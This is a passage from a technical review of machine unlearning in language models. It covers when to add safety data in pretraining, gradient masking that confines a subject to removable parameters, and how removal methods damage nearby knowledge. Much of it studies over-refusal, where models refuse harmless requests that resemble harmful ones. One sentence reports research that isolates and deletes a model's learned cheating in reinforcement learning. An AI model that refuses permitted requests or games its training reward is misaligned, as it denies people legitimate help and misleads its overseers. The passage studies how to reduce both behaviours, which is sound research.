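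Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested a much wider range of starting times. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe. The safety data included refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger. In some versions, a special token also marked harmful passages.

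With ordinary text generation, models that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of training complied with the fewest harmful requests. For models further fine-tuned on mathematics, the researchers favour a start at 20% to 60% in their summary but at 0% to 20% when describing the detailed results. Both ranges include 20%, so that is the safest reading. Starting at 0% was best when a search procedure used the special token to avoid harmful continuations. Earlier starts also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the models' final layer.

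The results are more mixed than Feng and colleagues suggest when they cite this work as evidence that safety data has more effect the earlier it begins. The schedules that started earlier also included more safety data in total, and all three continued it to the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compares longer with shorter exposure, and it doesn't test whether early safety data would still help if it stopped halfway through.

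The results for early and late data are compatible if the two have different effects. Early data may influence which features and pathways a model develops, as the results with synthetic sentences and music suggest. Late data may determine which of these the model uses most when fine-tuning begins, and that influence can fade with modest further training. If so, early exposure followed by more of the same data later should protect a skill better than either alone. The music experiment comes closest to testing this, but its models trained on little or no web text between post-training and the final fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how long the benefit of either stage would last.

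Protecting a behavior from later training also differs from removing one selectively. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw safety text last kept more of its refusals of harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones. The models' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a separate classifier. Safety text seems to have made refusal in general more durable, so a developer who later wanted to train away only the unnecessary refusals might find those harder to remove too.

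## Language models trained to keep two subjects apart

The order of training affects how far a model separates two tasks, but only indirectly. In gradient masking, a more direct method, the developer reserves a small part of the network for one subject and controls which training examples can change which parameters. Deleting the reserved part afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. Wybitul and colleagues instead used masking to make six language models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, then tested whether ordinary removal methods did less damage in the models with more separation.

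### How masking works

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). During training, the method multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the example change the parameters there as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks the change. Masking does not affect the forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, so every part still contributes to the output.

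A refinement from December 2025, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), blocks the gradients of the parameters themselves. The original version blocked gradients of the values passing between layers, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. For Wikipedia, SGTM reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology, and treats articles in three ways:

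| Training text | Reserved part in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | On | Reserved part only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Off (set to zero) | Everything except the reserved part |
| The remaining 90% | On | All |

Switching off the reserved part for some articles trains the rest of the network to work without it. Otherwise, deleting that part could damage predictions on every subject.

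The last group gets ordinary training, and some of its articles contain unlabelled biology. Much of what the model learns from them still ends up in the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds useful features there. Those features then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so the rest of the network has less error to correct.

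A simple example shows why this can work better than filtering out the labelled text. Suppose a model's knowledge of a fact is a + b, where a is in the reserved part and b is elsewhere, and training raises the sum from 0 to 1. Labelled text changes only a, while unlabelled text changes both equally. If 80% of the text about the fact is labelled, a grows five times as fast as b, and they end at about 0.83 and 0.17. Deleting the reserved part then leaves only about 0.17. Filtering would discard the labelled 80%, but enough training on the other 20% could still raise b to 1.

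In one test, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's internal representation. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks had never applied to them. Absorption seems to require the reserved part to be on when the model reads unlabelled text. A rival design that sent all unlabelled text through a separate module showed no absorption.

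Deleting the part of a model reserved for one subject can still damage its performance on others. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues masked gradients on 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The removal became selective only after 32 steps of retraining on general text. After further training on two virology examples, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

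### Removing Spanish and biology

SGTM's developers first trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. To imitate labelling errors, they left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, the largest model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, a measure of leakage, was lower in larger models.

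SGTM made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. The missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, list non-random errors as an open problem for methods of this kind.

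The biology experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. The table compares SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. It expresses each loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

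| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Training without biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Training without biology or the related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better on general subjects because they spent the saved computing on more general text.

The model trained without biology articles is the retraining reference for deleting those articles. Its penalty on related subjects was only 7%, so by that standard most of SGTM's 38% was interference. The SGTM paper instead compares the models' loss on biology at any given loss on related subjects, and SGTM's was higher than either filtered model's. This comparison makes more sense when the aim is to remove a capability, because the biology in medical articles should then go too. But it compares the finished SGTM model with the biology-filtered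 model partway through training.

Some loss on related subjects may be unavoidable. Cloud and colleagues expect masking to improve the trade-off between entangled capabilities but not eliminate it. Anthropic, an AI company that collaborated on a later masking method, warns that some hazardous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

SGTM removed knowledge more thoroughly than fine-tuning with RMU did. When retrained on a mixture of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. The two filtered models needed 325 and 350 steps, while the model from which RMU had removed biology needed only 50.

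Strict masking also slows the learning of biology, because the labelled articles can change only a small part of the network. The SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion. A looser version with a larger reserved part reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and its penalty after deletion was still 88%.

### Six models with different amounts of masking

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia data. They used ordinary training first, then SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They put the masked steps at the end because, if these had been scattered through training, absorption would have separated biology strongly even in models with little masking. They never deleted the reserved part. They used masking only to vary the separation, and the removal methods used no information about it.

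Medicine, chemistry and earth science served as adjacent subjects. During training, SGTM treated them like any other subject outside biology.

All three measures of entanglement showed more separation between biology and the rest as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models formed two groups of three. This may be because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve during training. If it fell to nearly zero, the last 40% of steps made up only about an eighth of the total step size, while the last 60% made up about a third.

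Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two thirds as much as from the distant ones. The adjacent and distant subjects also separated slightly from each other, although the masking treated them the same. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology.

### Weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence

The researchers removed biology from each model with RMU and two other methods.

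Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) addresses a weakness of gradient ascent that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced to its gradient. If p is the probability of the correct next token, the gradient of log p is

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

Gradient ascent scales each token's update by 1/p, where p is the token's probability, so the tokens that the model has already forgotten can receive the largest updates. WGA multiplies each token's log probability by p^α and holds this weight fixed during each step, which changes the factor from 1/p to p^(α−1). For a token with a probability of 0.01, the factor is 100 under gradient ascent and 1 under WGA with α = 1.

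In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent reduced performance on the retained data about as much as on the target data, or more. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) did much less harm relative to what it removed. Wang and colleagues compare its effect to that of stopping gradient ascent early.

Wybitul and colleagues set α to 0.1, which only reduces the factor from 100 to 63. Their version of WGA was therefore close to ordinary gradient ascent, and its stability must have depended largely on other precautions. They added the ordinary loss on retained text, ran at most 50 steps and stopped early if the model had forgotten enough.

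Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values θ₀. It minimises

retain loss − λ · √[mean of (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²]

where λ sets the strength of the push. The method comes from research on image classifiers. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that accuracy on a forget set could recover from about 50% to nearly 100% when they fine-tuned a classifier on retained images alone. Models whose parameters had moved further from the original were more resistant to such recovery, which suggested making distance part of the objective.

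WDR never trains on the forget set. It can damage any knowledge that the retain data doesn't protect, including biology. Separating biology from the retained subjects might therefore help WDR less than it helps methods that target biology directly.

### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues tried six settings for WGA, six for WDR and four for RMU. They ran each setting with five unlearning seeds on each of the six models, for a total of 480 removal runs. The table compares the three models with the most masking to the unmasked one, at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

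| Method | Rise in loss on retained subjects | Rise in loss on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| WDR | About 1.3 times smaller, but error bars overlap | Same order of models, but error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear order |

The results are clearest for WGA, which damaged retained subjects most in the unmasked model at every level of forgetting. The six models also formed the same two groups as in the entanglement measures. For WDR, the more separated models did better on average, but the error bars overlap, so this is weak evidence.

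RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as WDR did, so even a fourfold reduction in that damage is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking did as well as the models with the most masking, although its biology representations were hardly more separate than those of the unmasked model. Something other than the measured entanglement must have affected its result.

The adjacent subjects are the closest test of a related kept task, and they suffered more damage than the distant ones. The fourfold reduction under WGA is therefore the experiment's strongest result for a developer who wants to remove biology but keep medicine. RMU may have shown no clear order only because the damage was too small for differences between models to be measured. Wybitul and colleagues prefer this explanation to the conclusion that separation has no effect.

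### Other differences between the models

All six models had the same forget set and removal methods, so the results can't be due to differences in either. Earlier studies had varied the forget set or the method. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the more entangled forget sets also contained more memorised images.

However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes more than entanglement. It concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters and trains the rest of the network to predict text on other subjects with those parameters switched off. The knowledge meant to be kept could therefore survive removal because it no longer depends on the parameters that removal changes most. This is also a kind of separation, but of parameters rather than representations. Masking also keeps labelled biology articles from changing the shared parameters in the last part of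 training, so the models differ in how recently their shared parameters were trained on biology.

The models probably also differed in how much biology they knew. SGTM's developers found that masking every step made a model much worse at biology before deletion, and Wybitul and colleagues reserved the same number of heads and units. A rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that started with a worse loss. It could bring that model closer to the loss of one that had never seen biology articles, or it could be easier to cause because the model's knowledge was weaker.

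A control model would help separate these effects. Researchers could apply the same masks to a random 3.7% of articles instead of the biology ones, then remove biology as before. If the damage also fell in that model, the benefit would come from masked training in general. To address the difference in knowledge, they could train the heavily masked models longer, until all six had the same loss on biology.

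### One trained model for each level

The five seeds are repeats of the removal run only. Each level of masking has one trained model, so the error bars leave out the variation between trained models. The factor of about 4 depends heavily on the single unmasked model. If that model were unusually fragile, all the comparisons with it would exaggerate the benefit.

The trend over six models provides some replication. If masking had no effect and the models differed only by chance, there would be a one in twenty chance that the three with the most masking all had less damage than the other three. This is modest evidence, and the three removal methods are not independent tests of the trend, because a model that happened to be robust could do well under all of them. Training several new models at 0% and 100% masking would be more informative than doing more removal runs on these six.

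The copy experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, with many trained models for each curriculum but much smaller networks and an artificial task. It created separation through a curriculum, while the other experiment used masking, and the two methods are unlikely to have the same side effects. Their agreement therefore makes it more likely that separation itself protects the kept task.

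### Later models with removable parts

Roland and colleagues repeated the original training with three seeds. They gave a small model a separate module for each of four topics in children's stories. Text on a topic always updated that topic's module but updated the shared parameters only about 30% of the time. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. The model scored 0.95 on the topics whose modules stayed on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. In one example, the model scored 0.61 on a deleted topic, compared with 0.65 for filtering. The method's results also stayed close to those of filtering in their tests on virology, which used models with up to 5 billion parameters.

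Masking can also isolate behaviours. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined an 8-billion-parameter model's learning from detected cheating to removable parameters. Deleting those parameters nearly eliminated cheating while preserving the model's improvement on the intended task.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested subjects much more closely related than biology and medicine. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, without masking gradients. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's selected neurons, where few other articles interfered with them, while facts repeated in several articles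 tended to be stored in the shared neurons.

When Ghosal and colleagues switched off one article's neurons, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article but kept those that related articles also contained. Its performance closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced knowledge of both kinds of fact at similar rates, but the comparison puts these two methods at a disadvantage because they apparently trained on the target article without retain data.

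## Damage to nearby knowledge and over-refusal in existing models

Most developers who want to remove something a model has learned start with a finished model that was trained without planning for removal. Tests of such models show damage to related knowledge and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Questions at growing distance from a removed subject

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how damage changes with distance from the removed subject. They started with the 1,273 biology questions in the WMDP benchmark and generated new questions in four steps:

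1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, names the Wikipedia topic that each question tests. A question about how anthrax makes its toxin, for instance, gives *Bacillus anthracis*. The 1,273 questions gave 584 topics.
2. A search tool ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each article's text.
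3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article.
4. Claude writes five multiple-choice questions from those facts, with four options each.

This produced 352,961 different questions. For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include one on influenza A. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500, the articles are mostly unrelated to the topic. The damage at distance x is

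ripple(x) = average of (accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal) over topics at distance x

The same rank can mean a different degree of relatedness for different topics. An article ranked 400th for influenza may still be about viruses, while one ranked 50th for a topic with little coverage may already be unrelated. The main analysis therefore uses the cosine similarity between embeddings. When paid volunteers compared a topic among the ten closest with one far away, they picked the one ranked closer 85% to 97% of the time. They did no better than chance when both topics were far away, so the test supports comparisons between broad bands of distance but not between neighbouring ranks.

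Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using modified models that other researchers had released. Before removal, the model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target. After removal, accuracy was lowest near the target for all eight methods and recovered with distance for nearly all of them. The theory for linear models predicts damage near the forget set, and Dolgova and Stich had found the same pattern in image classifiers.

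The methods differed in how far the damage spread. After Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Accuracy stayed low at all distances after gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, and after Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model to withstand attempts to restore the knowledge. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, had found minimal losses.

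TAR and gradient difference also suppressed the target most strongly, so part of their wider damage may come from forgetting more. The damage also depended on the stage of removal. Accuracy under RMU fell steadily over eight saved versions of the model, while under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. The ELM curve resembles the temporary damage in the copy experiment, although that experiment taught the model a refusal symbol and ELM suppressed knowledge.

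The curves may also exaggerate how far the damage spreads. Each method removed all the hazardous biology at once, but the test measures distance from one topic at a time. An article far from anthrax may be close to smallpox, which the method also removed. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different distances, so some of the damage that appears far from one topic comes from removing a closer one. Measuring each article's distance from its nearest removed topic would correct this.

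### Removal that is too narrow

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions from the closest Wikipedia articles, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score might conclude that the model had lost the subject, when it could still answer many questions on closely related topics. A method can therefore leave much of the target knowledge in place and still damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

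Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying concepts. The gap could also have other causes. WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while Wikipedia also covers a good deal of ordinary biology, so a good method should cause a smaller drop on the new questions, which could account for part of the gap. The gap is also much smaller when distance is measured by cosine similarity than by rank.

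The position of the correct answers may also contribute. In the generated questions, the correct option is C 44% of the time and B 38% of the time. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would score 44%, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly distributed. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect their comparisons because the original and modified models answer the same questions, but it would if removal changed which letter a model chooses when it doesn't know the answer. Shuffling the options would show whether the imbalance affected the results.

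### Does similarity predict which concepts suffer?

An average over thousands of topics can follow a smooth curve even if the damage to individual topics is hard to predict. *I-CARE* examined individual pairs of concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. It used 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes. Three methods each removed one concept at a time, producing 900 modified models. Each model generated four images of every concept in the same group as the removed one, for a total of 360,000 images. The main score was the change in how well an image matched its description, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

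The concepts most similar to the removed one were damaged most in some cases but not in others. After one method removed the giant schnauzer, the four most damaged breeds were the four most similar to it. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, changed even more than the giant schnauzer itself. But when another method replaced indoor ice rinks with the moon, boxing rings got worse, while waterfalls and oil refineries improved slightly, even though the similarity measure rated them as more similar to ice rinks than boxing rings were.

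None of four similarity measures reliably predicted the damage across all groups and methods. In one of the more predictable cases, the correlation across 9,900 pairs was −0.28, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variance. Similarity was more useful for identifying the concepts most at risk. When a method called SPARE removed scenes, the most similar scene was among the five worst affected in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. For MUNBa, the method that did the most damage, the result was barely better than chance.

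Measurement noise probably explains some of the weak correlations. Each score came from only four images, and for people and scenes the researchers mistakenly used different random seeds before and after removal. Even so, the results suggest developers can use similarity to choose what to test first, but can't rely on it to rule out damage elsewhere.

The retain data had a much clearer effect. In a small experiment, SPARE removed football fields with three different retain sets. The table shows the average change in CLIP score, where a more negative number means more damage.

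| Retain set | Football fields | Four basketball and tennis courts | Five unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | −9.9 | −9.7 | 0.2 |
| Sports scenes only | −15.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| No sports scenes | −14.6 | −15.4 | −0.3 |

When the retain set had no sports scenes, the courts were damaged as much as the football fields. When it had only sports scenes, the courts were nearly unharmed, and the football fields changed even more than with the standard mixture, so weaker forgetting can't explain the protection. But the experiment tested only one concept and one method. The protected courts were also in the retain set, so the experiment doesn't show whether sports scenes outside that set would have been protected.

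### How refusals spread to harmless requests

When developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, the removed task is answering those requests, and a closely related kept task is answering harmless requests that resemble them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. In one example, a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Refusing is correct, but training may also link refusal to harmless cues, which the researchers call refusal triggers, such as the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

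To isolate the triggers, they had the language model GPT-4o make each harmful request harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to retrieve documents from it legally. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each less similar to the original. The table shows the percentage of these requests that a version of Llama 3 with weak safety training refused.

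| Training | Minimal change | Reworded | One element dropped | Several elements dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Refusals only | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Refusals and harmless examples | 71.4 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 45.4 |

We can learn little about similarity from the second row, because a model that refused everything would score almost the same. In the third row, where harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, refusals fell as the requests became less similar to the harmful ones. This fits the trigger explanation, but the last version is also vaguer, and that alone may make refusal less likely.

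Besides the wording of a request, the task itself seems to matter a good deal to whether a model wrongly refuses. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to carry out harmless tasks on text that was sometimes sensitive, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The model wrongly refused 37% of translation requests and 28% of sentiment requests, but only 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words of a sentence. The number of texts varied between tasks, so differences in content may contribute to this gap.

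Over-refusal can persist even when training includes correct answers to harmless requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with gradients. For a harmless request that looks dangerous, let g_help be the gradient of the loss on a helpful answer and g_refuse the gradient of the loss on a refusal. Let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful requests paired with refusals. A small training step on the harmful requests, with learning rate η, gives

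change in log [p(refusal) / p(helpful answer)] ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

Refusal therefore becomes relatively more likely if g_refuse has a larger inner product with ḡ than g_help does. The gradients from different harmful requests are also similar, partly because refusals tend to use the same phrases, so these small changes add up over many steps.

In tests on three models, a condition that guarantees this effect for small steps held for 70% to 84% of harmless requests that the models hadn't seen in training. The formula was less successful at predicting which requests would change most, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and actual changes. The gradients therefore help explain why over-refusal occurs, but they don't reliably predict which requests a model will refuse.

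### Matched data and changed gradients

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues pair the triggers with helpful answers and add these pairs to the refusal training. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used training set. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.

| Test | Before refusal training | With general instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
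| Ordinary chat (Koala), refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench, refused | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench), refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal, though the model still refused harmless requests more often than it had before refusal training. The paper describes the refusal rate as lower than the original, but its own scores contradict this. The model also answered harmful requests more often, so some of the improvement may come from weaker refusal training overall.

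The comparison may also understate the benefit of the general instructions, because they may have had too little influence on training. A model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions would not normally refuse nearly all school mathematics problems. A more controlled test replaced the matched requests with the less similar versions. Refusals of ordinary chat rose from 21% to 55% when the versions could drop one element and to 60% when they could drop several. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 8% to about 4%. Closely matched data therefore protected harmless requests better, but the model also answered more harmful ones. Closely related retain data also gave the best protection in the football-field experiment.

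Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, changes the gradients. It first computes the gradients for 200 harmful requests paired with refusals and finds the ten directions that account for most of their variation. If P is the projection onto those directions, GOAL replaces the gradient g of each correctly answered over-refusal example with

g − Pg

It leaves the gradients for harmful and ordinary requests unchanged. A second loss term pushes the final-layer representations of harmful requests away from those of harmless requests that resemble them.

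Removing Pg from the gradient is counterproductive when Pg would have made refusal less likely. Chen and colleagues derived a condition under which the projection reduces the tendency to refuse, and the condition held for 70% to 76% of the harmless requests they tested.

They fine-tuned three models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. The table shows the percentage of new OR-Bench requests that each model answered.

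| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 26 | 20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| With projection only | 66 | 72 | 70 |
| With separation loss only | 64 | 69 | 66 |
| GOAL (both) | 70 | 77 | 73 |

For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the new data, and GOAL added 11 to 14 points. Half of the 100 over-refusal examples came from OR-Bench itself. On two benchmarks that supplied no training data, Llama 2 7B answered 92% and 88% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning, and 97% and 90% after GOAL. Safety changed little. On JailbreakBench, for example, 96% of that model's responses to harmful requests were safe before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after GOAL.

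Developers can also intervene while a model is running, without retraining it. A common method computes the average difference between a model's representations of refused and answered requests, scales it to a direction r of length 1, and removes that direction from each representation h:

h ← h − (h · r) r

Maskey and colleagues computed r from refusals of harmful requests. Removing r reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. An alternative that adjusts the intervention to the task had a better trade-off. It eliminated over-refusal in the test and left correct refusals at 30%, though the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. These results come from single runs.

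### Where harmless and harmful requests overlap

The three studies differ on whether the model confuses harmful and harmless requests. Maskey and colleagues conclude that it represents them differently from the early layers onward. A linear probe distinguished over-refusals from correct refusals almost perfectly, starting at the first of the model's 32 layers. Around layer 12, requests clustered by task, and the harmless requests that the model refused lay within those clusters, close to requests for the same task that it answered.

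Chen and colleagues could distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Llama 2 13B showed the same pattern, with clear separation at layer 14. Xue and colleagues averaged similarities from layer 15 onwards and found that the ordinary requests a model refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered. Because these triggers are harmless rewrites of harmful requests, the result doesn't directly show that the model confuses harmless requests with harmful ones.

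Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. A probe can separate two groups of requests by differences in wording. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups came from different datasets, so the result at the first layer is weak evidence that the model detected which requests were harmful. Chen and colleagues judged overlap from two-dimensional plots of the directions of greatest variation. Two groups can overlap in such a plot and still be easy to separate along a third direction. Applying the same probe to matched pairs, such as Xue and colleagues' harmful requests and their minimal rewrites, would avoid both problems.

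Overlap in late layers could also result from over-refusal. If a model is about to give the same refusal to two requests, its final representations of them will probably be similar even if it distinguished the requests earlier. To test this, researchers could take harmless requests that look equally suspicious and compare those the model refuses with those it answers. If only the refused ones overlap with harmful requests, and only after the layer where the decision to refuse appears, the overlap probably reflects the decision instead of causing it.

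Intervention results are also mixed on which layers matter. When Chen and colleagues applied GOAL to different parts of Llama 2 7B, the model answered 62% of OR-Bench requests for layers 1 to 11, 77% for layers 12 to 22 and 56% for layers 23 to 32. This supports a role for the middle layers. But applying GOAL to layers 14 to 24 gave only 62%, although nine of those eleven layers are also in the best block, and layer 13 alone gave 53%. The drop from 77% to 62% could mean that layers 12 and 13 are essential in combination with later ones, or that results vary considerably between runs.

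It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models. Maskey and colleagues measured how well a single direction could summarise the refusal directions for different tasks. In Llama, that direction captured 80% for correct refusals but only 47% for over-refusals. The difference was only 4 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 6 points in Gemma 3 4B. The claim that over-refusal needs a different direction for each task is therefore well supported only for Llama.

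### The missing comparison of training histories

None of these studies varied the order of pretraining, so they can't show whether it caused the damage. Rinberg and colleagues came closest to comparing training histories when they repeated the ELM test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, and the RMU test on Zephyr. The curves were nearly identical to those for Llama, and the researchers concluded that the pattern of damage depends much more on the removal method than on the model.

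That seems to conflict with the copy experiment by Bruijns and colleagues, in which the same fine-tuning had very different effects on models with different curricula. But the language models may have had similar curricula. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the four models represent only three pretraining runs, and all three probably mixed hazardous biology with ordinary biology throughout, much like a balanced curriculum. If so, we would expect similar curves even if a different training order could have changed them.

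Knowledge closer to the removed subject can also suffer more damage for reasons other than entanglement. Scientific papers about anthrax mention other bacteria, so using them as a forget set trains the model directly against some of the neighbouring knowledge, which could suffer even if the model stored it separately. The experiments with matched data and GOAL do support causal conclusions, because the researchers started from the same model and changed the fine-tuning. But they don't show how the model came to represent the two kinds of request as it did.

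One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison, DCR, tries to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones before safety training. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 tests of over-refusal, while adding GOAL's separation loss during fine-tuning did better in 11 and tied in two. These results give little support for separating the tasks in advance, but DCR also used different training data, reduced general ability, and started with models that had already learned to refuse.

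Researchers could test this directly by training language models from scratch on the same text in different orders, with several training seeds for each order. Some models would see ordinary microbiology first and the hazardous specialities mostly later, others would see the reverse, and the rest would see a constant mixture. Researchers would then remove the hazardous subject from all of them and compare the RippleBench curves at equal forgetting. If the copy result carries over, both sequential curricula should reduce the damage near the target. If only one of them reduces it, then it matters which subject comes first, as it did for the synthetic sentences.

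A version that needs less compute could start with copies of one partly trained model that has not yet learned to refuse. Researchers would continue training the copies on text about harmful activities and closely matched harmless text, in different orders, then give every copy the same refusal training. They would measure the angle between the representations of harmful and harmless requests before refusal training, and test for over-refusal repeatedly during it. If separation reduces over-refusal, the copies that start with the widest angles should refuse the fewest harmless requests, including when over-refusal peaks.

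## Comparisons of removal methods

A developer who starts with a finished model can't change the order in which it learned its tasks or use gradient masking during pretraining, but can still choose the direction of each removal step, when to forget and when to repair, and which parameters may change. Researchers have proposed new methods for all of these choices and report that nearly all of them do less damage than older methods. Readers can infer little about interference from these reports unless the kept task was close to the removed one and the methods forgot similar amounts. They also need to know whether the removal run trained on examples of the kept task and how many original models the researchers tested.

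### Projecting the forgetting gradient

Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient of the loss on the retain set. To avoid the damage that gradient ascent does when their inner product is positive, projection subtracts the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

projected g_f = g_f − [(g_f · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

*Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024) used this step, and the GOAL method for over-refusal uses a similar one.

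Suppose the gradient of the forget loss is g_f = (3, 1) and the gradient of the retain loss is g_r = (1, 1). Their inner product is 4 and ‖g_r‖² is 2, so the projected gradient is (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 1) = (1, −1). This is perpendicular to g_r, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. But at the same learning rate, it raises the forget loss only a fifth as fast as a step along g_f, since (3, 1) · (1, −1) = 2 and (3, 1) · (3, 1) = 10.

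In general, projection preserves a fraction 1 − cos² of the forgetting, where cos is the cosine between the gradients. At a cosine of 0.99, it preserves about 2%. Projection therefore slows forgetting most when the tasks are most alike. Larger steps can compensate, but they increase the damage from curvature. In the example, if the curvature is equal in all directions, a projected step that forgets as much as the original one does five times the second-order damage.

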